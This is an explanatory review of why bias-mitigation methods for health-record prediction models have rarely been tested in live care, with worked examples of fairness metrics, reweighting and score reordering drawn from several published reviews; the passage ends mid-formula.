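# Bias mitigation in AI models built from health records: why it has rarely been tested in live care

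## Prediction models built from health records, and what correcting their bias means

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions and notes. Researchers and companies use large collections of these files to train models that predict events such as a patient's sudden decline on the ward or return to hospital within a month of discharge. A model is biased when the accuracy of its predictions, or its selection of patients for care, differs systematically between groups. A bias-mitigation method is a change to the model's data, training or output meant to reduce that difference. Researchers have published dozens of these methods. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior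 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this literature and found none that anyone had tested in a working clinic.

### From stored records to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants a warning when a patient on a general ward is about to deteriorate. The developers start with the records of, say, 100,000 past stays. They choose to count a patient as deteriorating if the records show a transfer to intensive care or death within the next 24 hours. This recorded outcome is called the label. They also choose the inputs, perhaps age, pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and recent blood tests. Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels, and the developers test it on stays they held back from training.

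On the ward, software feeds each patient's current data to the model every hour and gets back a score. A score of 0.14 means a predicted risk of 14%. Nurses would find it hard to act on a stream of scores, so the hospital sets a threshold, say 0.10, and an alert appears on the nurse's screen when a score crosses it. With a lower threshold, the model flags a larger share of the patients who go on to deteriorate (its sensitivity) but also produces more false alarms. An alert changes a patient's care only if someone acts on it, and the nurse who sees it may examine the patient, call a doctor, or decide that nothing is wrong.

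Using transfer to intensive care as the label is suspect, because that label records a decision by staff rather than how ill the patient was.

### How bias gets in

The simplest source of bias is unrepresentative data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model meant to predict deaths from sepsis across the United States but trained on data from one hospital. It will be least accurate for the kinds of patient that the hospital seldom sees. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and researcher at Berkeley, said on a podcast that most published health algorithms come from Palo Alto, Boston and Rochester, Minnesota (Williams (2024), in *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*).

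Missing data are harder to spot, because a blank in a record looks the same for everyone. A blood test appears only if a clinician ordered it, and a patient who rarely sees doctors has a sparse history. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer gave the example of two women with no family history of breast cancer on record. The blank is reassuring for a woman whose family always had good access to care, but it means much less for a Black woman whose mother and grandmother had little access, since any cancer they had may have gone undiagnosed. A model with no information about race has to treat the two blanks alike.

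Another problem is label bias, which occurs when the recorded outcome measures the true outcome less well in one group than in another. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, treat it as a separate fairness concern from unequal error rates, with good reason. Adding records from a neglected group can help with unrepresentative data, but if the label is biased, it only makes the model better at predicting that faulty label. The usual test on held-back records won't reveal the problem, because those records carry the same faulty label.

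### The standard case: cost in place of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known example of label bias, a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year in the United States; Obermeyer later put the figure at 150 million. Wyden (2024), in a statement to the Senate Finance Committee, named the score's developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

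The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims, so it was not strictly EHR-based. They included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. To check the model, the researchers used health records to compare the scores it had given 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015 with each patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision, and did not consider the rest.

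Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia were also worse.

The cause was the label Optum had trained the score to predict, which was next year's medical spending. The score predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an audit against that label would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to access, discrimination and distrust. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underrate Black patients' illness.

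The most quoted estimate of what a fairer score would have done is a rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from actual enrollment by a health system. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

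They also trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third, changing only the label. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group (the top 3%) were Black. The share was 21.0% with avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model, and for a larger share of all chronic illness.

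Live use supplied one further comparison, since doctors had the last word on many enrolments. The whole sample was 11.9% Black.

| How patients enter the programme | Share Black | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% | Live use |
| At random within each band of the original score, at the real enrolment rates | 18.3% | Simulation |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | Simulation |
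| Worst predicted health within each band of the original score | 26.9% | Simulation |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | Simulation |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors correct a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the correction, because their own test shows that the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result, too, comes from stored data. The score became fairer, but that does not mean that health systems went on to enroll more Black patients (more equal treatment), let alone that Black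 patients' diabetes or blood pressure moved closer to that of White patients (a smaller disparity in health).

New York's regulators later told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The 2019 paper describes an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and the hope of including improvements in a future version. In the interview with Williams, Obermeyer recalled that the company's engineers had willingly helped build a less biased version, but that the company's response then "took a turn for the worse", which he attributed to fear of litigation. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". None of these accounts includes a count of who entered the programme under a corrected score. In June 2026,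 the health-policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer for *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) and was still asking how far the industry had come.

### Where a developer can intervene

Gadhoumi and colleagues sort mitigation methods by the stage at which they act, and the ward alert can illustrate each one.

Developers can reduce bias before training by changing what the model predicts or which inputs it receives. Replacing cost with chronic conditions changes what the model predicts. For the ward alert, developers might replace transfer to intensive care with a measure of physiological collapse, such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure. They can also leave out race or sex, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, but this does not guarantee a fair model. The Optum score was racially biased even though it had no information about race.

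Preprocessing changes the training data. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 109,490 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, of whom 86.3% were White and 13.7% Black. To give both groups equal weight in training, a developer could count each Black patient's record about 6.3 times. Resampling has much the same effect by repeating records from the smaller group or dropping some from the larger.

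In-processing changes the training procedure. Ordinary training minimises prediction error alone. The developer can add a penalty, so that training minimises

error + λ × (gap in sensitivity between groups),

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Another technique, adversarial learning, pairs the model with a second network that tries to guess each patient's group from the model's output, and trains the model to make that guess fail.

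Postprocessing corrects a trained model's output without changing the model. If the ward alert gives older women a 10% risk on average and 15% of them deteriorate, the hospital can adjust their scores upwards. Barda and colleagues, whose work Tseng and colleagues review, recalibrated a heart-disease score and a fracture score this way, each on more than a million patients. The subgroups were defined by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Setting a separate alert threshold for each group is a cruder form of postprocessing.

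Obermeyer and colleagues argue that correcting label bias requires only a better label, not a new statistical technique. This is persuasive when the data already contain a better label, as theirs did, but hospital records don't identify patients who should have gone to intensive care and did not.

### Four fairness metrics and one table of counts

Researchers use fairness metrics, numbers that compare a model's behaviour between groups, to judge whether any of these changes worked. Suppose the ward alert runs on 1,000 patients from each of two groups. It gives every patient a score of either 18% or 2% and flags those with 18%.

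| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 45 | 18 |
| Flagged, stayed stable | 205 | 82 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 15 | 18 |
| Not flagged, stayed stable | 735 | 882 |

Deterioration is more common in group a (60 patients, or 6%) than in group b (36, or 3.6%). In the formulas below, A is the patient's group and R is the score. Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient, and Y = 1 means the patient deteriorates. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among patients for whom Z holds.

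Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Here the shares are 250/1,000 = 25% and 100/1,000 = 10%, so the alert fails.

Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The alert catches 45 of 60 deteriorating patients in group a (75%) and 18 of 36 in group b (50%). It fails again.

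Equalised odds adds a requirement of equal false-alarm rates among patients who stay stable:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The false-alarm rates are 205/940 = 21.8% and 82/964 = 8.5%, a third failure.

Calibration within groups requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group, and that risk to match the score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) = r

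The alert is fair by this metric because patients with the same score deteriorate at the same rate in both groups. Among patients with a score of 18%, 45 of 250 in group a and 18 of 100 in group b deteriorate, which is 18% in each group. Among those with a score of 2%, 15 of 750 in group a and 18 of 900 in group b deteriorate, which is 2% in each group.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Write p for the share of a group that deteriorates and v for the share of its flagged patients who do. Counting patients gives

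false-alarm rate = sensitivity × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v]

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same v but different p, their false-alarm rates must differ. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) credit Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova with the general result that calibration and equalised odds can both hold only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal outcome rates. Statistical parity, which requires flagging equal shares of both groups, also conflicts with equalised odds when outcome rates differ. A model can then satisfy both only if it flags stable patients as often as deteriorating ones, which makes its alerts useless.

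Equalizing one metric across groups makes another worse, as the table shows. To raise sensitivity in group b to 75%, the hospital must catch nine more deteriorating patients, and all the remaining ones are among the 900 with a score of 2%. Flagging half of those 900 at random would, on average, find nine and add 441 false alarms. A real score takes many values, so the trade-off would usually be less severe, but raising sensitivity would still add false alarms.

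Coots and colleagues show the same effect in lung cancer screening, using a threshold of 2% risk, where they assume a scan's expected benefit equals its expected harm. In their trial data, 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants were above this threshold. To screen every group at the White rate, the threshold would have to fall to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and rise to about 2.6% for Black people. Some Black people who stood to benefit from a scan would no longer be offered one, and many Asian and Hispanic people would have scans likely to do them more harm than good.

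Their objection is strong if the risk estimates are right for every group. It is weaker where the label is biased, because a recorded risk of 2% may then correspond to different true risks in different groups. Three of the four metrics have the same weakness because they depend on Y, the label taken from the record. The Optum score, for example, was close to calibrated when Y was spending.

### The ladder of testing

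Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, requires clinical algorithms to pass through four stages. Gadhoumi and colleagues use these stages to assess research on bias mitigation.

The work begins with model development, where developers test the model retrospectively, on stored records of past care. All the calculations in the table above belong to this stage. So does testing the model on records from a second hospital, which is a harder test but still uses past patients.

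In silent evaluation, the model runs on live data but clinicians see no alerts. For the ward alert, this would show whether blood results arrive in time for the hourly score, and whether a gap in sensitivity that had closed on old records stays closed for current patients. It cannot show how nurses would respond to the alert.

Effectiveness evaluation gives the model to a small group of users and compares its performance and uptake with the existing standard of care. This is the earliest stage at which a mitigation method could change how staff treat patients.

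In general deployment, the model is used in ordinary clinical work and monitored regularly in case its performance drifts. The Optum score was already in wide routine use when Obermeyer and colleagues found its bias, but the 84% correction had passed only a retrospective test.

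## What the published mitigation studies tested

Most other corrections have also performed well on stored data without being tested in live care. Several teams that have reviewed this literature since 2022 reached nearly the same finding, although they searched for different things and sometimes disagree about whether a particular method worked.

### Two reviews with one study in common

Chen and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2010 and December 2023. They included only studies of models trained and tested on EHR data, and excluded imaging. They also required each paper to have a clear method for handling bias and to evaluate the effect of that bias, which ruled out 80 of the 117 papers they read in full. Twenty studies remained from 450 records. Five only measured bias. The other 15 tried to reduce it, 11 by changing the training data, three by changing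 the training procedure and one by adjusting the output.

Nine of the 20 studies used MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. Only five of the 20 studies used a second dataset. The smallest study had 555 patients and the largest had 604,389.

Gadhoumi and colleagues admitted more kinds of model but concentrated on racial and ethnic bias. Their 35 studies include models that read electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and insurance claims. All 35 were retrospective, and 29 used data from the United States. (The published counts are off by one: 346 papers from databases plus nine from web searches, less 319 exclusions, leaves 36.)

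The review came out in June 2026 but covers nothing after November 2022, so the studies it describes were at least three and a half years old at publication. Gadhoumi and colleagues had a defensible reason for the cutoff. They wanted to describe the field before ChatGPT, and they show that papers mentioning large language models and related terms increased more than tenfold from the following month.

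Only one study, by Allen and colleagues, appears in both reviews, so the finding that nobody had tested these methods in a working clinic is based on 54 different studies. However, one of the models, a Geisinger score for the risk of influenza complications, did reach patients.

### What counted as success

Most of the studies reported that mitigation helped. Of the 15 mitigation studies covered by Chen and colleagues, 12 reported better performance, two reported little change, and one had results that depended on the metric. Gadhoumi and colleagues count 30 of 35 studies (86%) as effective, three as ineffective and two as having no effect. Their abstract gives 85%, 8% and 5%, apparently because they cut off the decimals instead of rounding. A more important mismatch is that the abstract places 60% of the strategies in the "algorithm development and silent evaluation stages", while the text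 states that no study reached silent evaluation.

"Better performance" does not necessarily mean less bias. Eight of the 20 studies in Chen's review used no fairness metric, only measures such as overall accuracy, and all eight are among the 15 that set out to reduce bias. The review's tables suggest that a ninth, by Yin and colleagues, also used none. A tenth, by Getz and colleagues, used "percent bias", which measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average and does not compare groups. That leaves five of the 15 mitigation studies with a fairness metric in the ordinary sense.

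In some of the other ten studies, "bias" means an imbalance between common and rare outcomes rather than a difference between groups of patients. Zhu and colleagues wanted to predict readmission at hospitals in South Florida, but few patients came back. If 10% return, a model that predicts nobody will return is right 90% of the time but useless. The team resampled the data to correct this, and Huda and colleagues did something similar to classify the health of 2,425 prospective pilgrims in Indonesia. Resampling is a sensible way to handle rare outcomes, but it doesn't make a model work equally well for Black and White patients, or for men and women.

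The five studies that did use a fairness metric had mixed results. One team reduced the gaps between groups in predictions for liver-transplant patients without losing accuracy. Another, using the Vanderbilt records, tried three methods to make a heart-disease model fairer. Neither removing race and sex from the inputs nor resampling to equalize group sizes significantly reduced the bias. Resampling by the proportion of people who developed heart disease narrowed the gaps between men and women, but often slightly reduced accuracy. The other three studies, by Allen, Davoudi and Cui and their colleagues, are described below.

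Gadhoumi and colleagues warn that their review uses "effective" in whatever sense each study's authors used it. No two studies shared a threshold for success, and no research team asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter to them.

Without a shared standard, reviewers have reached opposite conclusions about a paper by Thompson and colleagues, who built a classifier that reads clinical notes for signs of opioid misuse. The classifier missed 32% of the Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of the White patients who did. The researchers tried two corrections. Lowering the threshold for Black patients from 0.3 to 0.2 reduced their miss rate to 25%. Recalibrating the model separately for each group resulted in miss rates of 24% for Black patients and 21% for White patients.

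Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) count this as a success in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) do too, writing in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), that both corrections eliminated the difference. Gadhoumi and colleagues list the study as one of three failures. The figures suggest a partial success. Recalibration cut the gap from 15 percentage points to 3, but 4 points of that 12-point reduction came from missing more White patients.

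Gadhoumi and colleagues report that every strategy applied during training was effective, including the "prejudice remover", a penalty term that Park and colleagues tested in a study of postpartum depression. Huang and colleagues describe that penalty as ineffective, and Tipton and colleagues found that it had no significant effect. Reweighting the same data worked far better, raising the rate at which the model flagged Black women from 0.31 to 0.79 times the rate for White women and cutting the gap in sensitivity from 19 points to 2. Gadhoumi and colleagues also classify the 2019 study of Optum's score as showing "no effect", despite its 84% reduction in bias.

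### What reviewers mean by "tested"

The abstract of *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023), a review of 109 articles, seems to contradict all this. It describes 45 applications that included "tools tested in health care settings", which a reader could easily take to mean that clinicians had used the tools on patients.

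"Tested in health care settings" seems to mean tested on health care data rather than in live care. Cary and colleagues found no prospective studies, and nearly all of the 45 applications dealt with bias before deployment. They say one article applied a mitigation strategy in clinical practice, but the article they cite, the 2019 study of Optum's score, tested its corrections only on stored data. Gadhoumi and colleagues later reused the same search, so the two reviews overlap heavily and should not count as independent findings.

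Huang and colleagues' review is easy to misread in a similar way. Of its 12 studies, one describes a model in routine use, Optum's, and two describe models that researchers had validated prospectively, including Thompson's opioid classifier. The Optum and Thompson models had been used on new patients, but only without the bias correction.

The AHRQ review is an exception, because Tipton and colleagues counted any healthcare algorithm, including simple equations. The 44 mitigation studies they included comprise 26 simulations or model comparisons, 17 cohort, cross-sectional or before-and-after studies, and one randomised trial. The most common strategy, used in 24 studies, was to remove race from a formula, and 19 of those studies concerned the equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. That equation has few inputs and hospitals can change it quickly, so Hoenig and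 colleagues could study patients who had joined a transplant list after their hospital dropped the race term. They found that 15% would not have qualified under the old equation.

The single trial, from 2013, was the most rigorous test in the review. It tested genetic information as an extra input for choosing doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Over the first four weeks, the genetic version did no better overall than the ordinary one, and it widened a gap by managing Black patients' treatment worse than White patients'. A University of Pennsylvania review, apparently a later version of the same work, covers a similar mix of studies. According to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, its 63 studies include 51 modelling studies, two prospective studies and one randomised trial.

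The largest count of studies is in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which included 467 papers on all kinds of medical AI. Of these, 267 proposed ways to reduce bias. All 467 used retrospective data, and 308 used only public datasets. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier version of the review, mentions experiments that compared clinicians' decisions with and without a model, but such experiments still use past cases.

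| Review | Literature covered up to | Mitigation studies | Tests on patients in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | September 2021 | 8 | None of a correction |
| Cary and colleagues | August 2022 | 45 | No prospective study |
| Gadhoumi and colleagues | November 2022 | 35 | None |
| Tipton and colleagues | 2023 | 44 | One randomised trial and some before-and-after studies, mostly of simple equations |
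| Chen and colleagues | December 2023 | 15 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Published June 2025 | 267 | None |

So the reviews' findings are consistent. For trained models, none of the reviews found a study that tested a mitigation method in live patient care.

### Reweighting deaths in intensive care

Allen and colleagues used data from 28,460 patients in MIMIC to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They started from the premise that existing mortality and early-warning scores were racially biased. They divided patients into age bands and, within each band, weighted every training record by the patient's race and whether the patient died.

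A standard rule for such weights is

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of patients who would have a given combination of race and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share who have it in the data. In a hypothetical example, an age band has 800 White patients, of whom 80 die, and 200 non-White patients, of whom 40 die.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
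|---|---|---|---|
| White, died | 80 | 1.20 | 96 |
| White, survived | 720 | 0.98 | 704 |
| Non-White, died | 40 | 0.60 | 24 |
| Non-White, survived | 160 | 1.10 | 176 |

Weighting changes the death rates from 10% and 20% to 12% for both groups, so within this age band race on its own no longer helps the model predict death. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the rates differed. If the records exaggerate the difference, the weights remove an error, but if non-White patients really did arrive sicker in ways the other inputs don't capture, the weighted model will underestimate their risk.

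Huang and colleagues report that the share of deaths the model missed differed by 1.6 percentage points between White and non-White patients (P = 0.20). Chen and colleagues add that the model was less biased and more accurate than existing mortality scores.

This is weaker evidence for reweighting than it seems because, as Huang and colleagues note, the study had no baseline model. The natural baseline would be the same model trained without the weights. A new machine-learning model differs from an old bedside score in many other ways that might explain the smaller gap. The P value doesn't strengthen the evidence either, because it means only that the data could not distinguish the gap from zero, which also happens when a study has too few deaths to detect one.

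The category "non-White" may also hide differences between the groups it combines. Tipton and colleagues describe a study of another severity score, OASIS, on the same database. OASIS predicted too many deaths in every group, but by different amounts. Actual deaths were 67% of the predicted number among Black patients, 64% among Hispanic patients, 81% among White patients and 95% among Asian patients. Pooling the Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would partly cancel these differences, because the Asian figure is above the White one and the other two are below it. A model could therefore pass Allen's test even if its errors for each of the three groups differed from its errors for White patients.

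### Reweighting that opened new gaps

Davoudi and colleagues used much the same technique and found that it could backfire. Their model predicted pain after surgery for 14,263 patients at the University of Florida's hospitals. They adjusted the weight of each combination of outcome and protected attribute, such as race or sex, one attribute at a time. Then they checked statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, which compares false-alarm rates between groups.

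Some gaps shrank. In other cases, the weights introduced bias where the original model had none.

This can happen because every patient belongs to several groups at once. In the invented example above, each non-White patient who died counts as 0.6 of a record. If most of those 40 patients were women, deaths among women also count for less, and the model may start to miss them. Davoudi and colleagues could detect such effects because they examined several attributes with several metrics. Allen and colleagues' result covers one attribute and one metric, so a similar side effect would have gone unnoticed.

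Statistical parity is also a strange goal for a pain model. Liu and colleagues give the example of clinicians who undertreat Black patients' pain because they believe Black people tolerate more of it. Where that happens, more Black patients will be in severe pain, and a good model should flag more of them. A correction that equalises flag rates across racial groups would conceal the undertreatment.

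### Reordering the scores

Cui and colleagues changed the order in which a model ranked patients, without changing the model itself. Theirs is the only study in Chen's review that adjusted a model's output. The model predicted coronary heart disease in 21,139 patients from MIMIC and 17,402 from eICU, another intensive-care database.

Their metric builds on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Cui and colleagues used a version that draws the two patients from different groups:

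xAUC(a, b) = P(a sick patient in group a scores higher than a healthy patient in group b)

The ranking is fair in this sense if xAUC(a, b) equals xAUC(b, a). Suppose a model ranks eight patients as follows, from highest to lowest score, with + for sick and − for healthy:

a+, a+, a−, b+, a−, b+, b−, b−

Both sick patients in group a rank above both healthy patients in group b, so xAUC(a, b) is 4 out of 4. In the four opposite comparisons, a sick patient in group b ranks above a healthy patient in group a only once, so xAUC(b, a) is 1 out of 4. If the hospital fills a limited number of clinic places by working down the list, a healthy patient from group a will get a place before either sick patient from group b.

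The method, called xOrder, keeps the order within each group and looks for a better way to merge the two lists. One possibility is

a+, a+, b+, b+, a−, a−, b−, b−

which raises xAUC(b, a) to 4 out of 4 and leaves xAUC(a, b) where it was. Everyone gains here because the model had ranked each group perfectly on its own. Real scores contain mistakes within each group, so lifting group b also lifts some of its healthy patients above sick patients in group a. xOrder therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

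loss of ranking accuracy + λ × gap in xAUC

Two lists of four patients can be merged in 70 ways, and two lists of thousands in far too many ways to try them all. Cui and colleagues therefore used dynamic programming, which builds the merged list one place at a time. The best list of the first i patients from group a and the first j from group b must end with either patient i from group a or patient j from group b, so the program only has to extend the best shorter lists it has already found.

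Chen and colleagues reported that xOrder consistently balanced accuracy and fairness better than the alternatives across several datasets and metrics. They compared the same scores with and without reordering, which is a stronger design than Allen's because it isolates the effect of the method.

Patients on a ward arrive one at a time, unlike those in a stored dataset, so a hospital would have to turn the reordering into a rule for adjusting each new score, with the patient's group as an input. An alert depends on a single threshold, whereas xAUC averages over the whole ranking. Much of the improvement in xAUC could therefore occur among patients whose scores are far from the threshold.

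### Work since 2023

Fewer reviews cover the period after 2023, and none of those in the table extends to 2026. The most recent large review, by Liu and colleagues, found only studies that used retrospective data.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) covers slightly later work, with a literature search up to October 2024 and references followed up until May 2025. They found 63 metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one measures clinical usefulness, by weighing the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones in each group. Matos and colleagues judge the clinical validation of these metrics inadequate. Newer studies may have better designs, but these reviews show no sign of a shift towards them.

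The largest gap is in research on language models. Cary and colleagues found few or no mitigation methods for generative AI, and Gadhoumi and colleagues deliberately covered only the period before it became widely used. Liu and colleagues included it and found that researchers had mostly studied how prompt wording changes the way a model represents different groups of people, rather than testing a corrected model that advises on patient care.

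### What old records can settle

In a retrospective study, researchers can run the original and the corrected model on exactly the same patients, an advantage that a clinic can't match. As Tipton and colleagues point out, any difference between the two models then can't be due to one of them happening to get healthier patients. If the gap in sensitivity falls from 19 points to 2, the correction caused the fall.

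Studies on old records are also good for ruling out methods, since they cost little and put no patient at risk. They showed, without a trial, that removing race and sex did little to reduce bias in the Vanderbilt model and that Davoudi's weights created new disparities.

A correction fitted to MIMIC-III, the version of the database used in seven of Chen's 20 studies, addresses the gaps that existed at one hospital from 2001 to 2012. Testing the correction on a second database helps, but the second is usually old too. The eICU data, for example, date from 2014 and 2015.

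Retrospective studies also depend on guesses about what would have followed from decisions that nobody made. Tipton and colleagues describe a study of 244 patients on ventilators in the Boston area in the spring of 2020. Hospitals had scored the patients in case they had to ration ventilators, which never became necessary. The researchers estimated who would have died under the strictest rationing rule by assuming that every survivor whose score was too poor to qualify for a ventilator would have died. On that assumption, rationing would have killed 44% of the Black patients and 29% of the others. The assumption is reasonable for patients who cannot breathe unaided, but a similar one is much harder to make for a ward alert, because the benefit depends on what a nurse does next. Tipton and colleagues warn that modelling studies cannot estimate how far staff will depart from an algorithm's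 advice.

### The missing failures

A success rate of 86% is high for any kind of medical research, and Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. All eight mitigation studies in Huang and colleagues' review also succeeded by the metrics their authors chose, and Cary and colleagues found some success in almost every article they reviewed. These figures are not independent, since at least seven of Huang's 12 studies are also among Gadhoumi's 35.

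Reviewers usually check for publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its sample size. If small studies report suspiciously large effects, other small studies that failed have probably gone unpublished. The check requires a common measure of effect, which these studies lack, so nobody can say how many failures are missing.

Researchers can also make a method look successful by choosing which fairness metric to report. If a method does nothing and each metric has an even chance of improving slightly by luck, a researcher who calculates four independent metrics has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of seeing at least one improve. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that chance, but Matos and colleagues found 63 to choose from. Outsiders will struggle to check the metrics a paper leaves out, because only 18 of Cary's 45 applications came with links to the code.

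Papers that compared several methods give the best hint that failed results are missing from the literature. Park and colleagues found that reweighting worked and the prejudice remover did not. The Vanderbilt team had one partial success and two failures. Huang and colleagues found two studies that made corrections during training, and in both the corrections failed to reduce bias and did worse than the alternatives. Such papers can report failures alongside a success, but a study of a single method leaves little to publish if the method fails. Only seven of Cary's 45 applications compared techniques for reducing racial bias.

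## Why a fairer score need not mean fairer care

Researchers judged almost all of these corrections by metrics calculated from a model's output. A patient benefits from a better output only if staff act on it and the action works, and both how often staff act and how well the action works can differ between patient groups.

### From an alert to a death prevented

For the ward alert, the benefit to a group of deteriorating patients is

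benefit = sensitivity × share of alerts acted on × effect of the action

In an invented example, 20 of every 100 deteriorating patients die in group A and 22 in group B when there is no model. An alert is then introduced that flags 60% of deteriorating patients in group A and 45% in group B. Staff act on 80% of these alerts in group A and 60% in group B, and acting prevents death in 10% of the patients they reach. Per 100 deteriorating patients, staff therefore act for 48 in group A (100 × 0.60 × 0.80), preventing 4.8 deaths, and for 27 in group B, preventing 2.7.

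The developers then apply a mitigation method that raises sensitivity in group B to 60%. The table shows the result and what would happen if staff acted on 80% of alerts in both groups.

| Per 100 deteriorating patients | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Original model | 15.2 | 19.3 | 4.1 |
| Corrected model | 15.2 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Original model, equal response | 15.2 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
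| Corrected model, equal response | 15.2 | 17.2 | 2.0 |

The correction closes the gap in sensitivity and prevents 0.9 more deaths in group B. But the mortality gap is still wider than it was before the hospital had a model, because staff act on fewer alerts in group B. Persuading staff to act on alerts equally often in both groups would have saved as many lives as correcting the model. Doing both would prevent 4.8 deaths in each group, which would only return the gap to its original 2.0. To reach 2.0 by changing the model alone, the developers would have to raise sensitivity in group B to 80%.

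The correction could also bring more false alarms, as higher sensitivity usually does. If nurses tired of them and acted on 45% of alerts in group B instead of 60%, the number of deaths prevented would fall back to 2.7.

Stored records supply only part of this calculation. A hospital can estimate sensitivity from them, provided the label is equally good in both groups and future patients resemble past ones. But the records predate the alert, so the hospital has to guess what share of alerts staff will act on, at best using responses to an older alert. The effect of acting is also hard to estimate. Records show which patients got prompt treatment and which of them died, but staff tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients can die more often even when the treatment works. A randomised trial of the treatment avoids this problem, though most trials are too small to show whether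 the effect differs between groups.

### Is the wider gap unfair?

The corrected alert is fairer than the original. Whether it is fairer than no alert depends on whether fairness is mainly about the gap between the groups or about how the worse-off group fares. The alert widens the gap because it helps the healthier group more, but it also cuts deaths in the worse-off group from 22 to 18.4. Switching it off would restore the old gap, but 8.4 more people would die among every 200 who deteriorate.

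That is a strong reason to keep the alert, but it doesn't excuse the difference in response. If nurses discount alerts about group B for no clinical reason, the hospital is treating those patients unfairly, and would be even if the mortality gap had narrowed. If more patients in group B have declined intensive treatment, a lower response may be right. Death counts alone can't distinguish these cases. The alert would be much harder to defend if nurses took time from group B to answer group A's alerts, because deaths in group B could then rise.

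Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a way to make such before-and-after comparisons. They score each group by its "subgroup net benefit":

sNB = 1 − π + (λ / N) × [TP − FP × t / (1 − t)]

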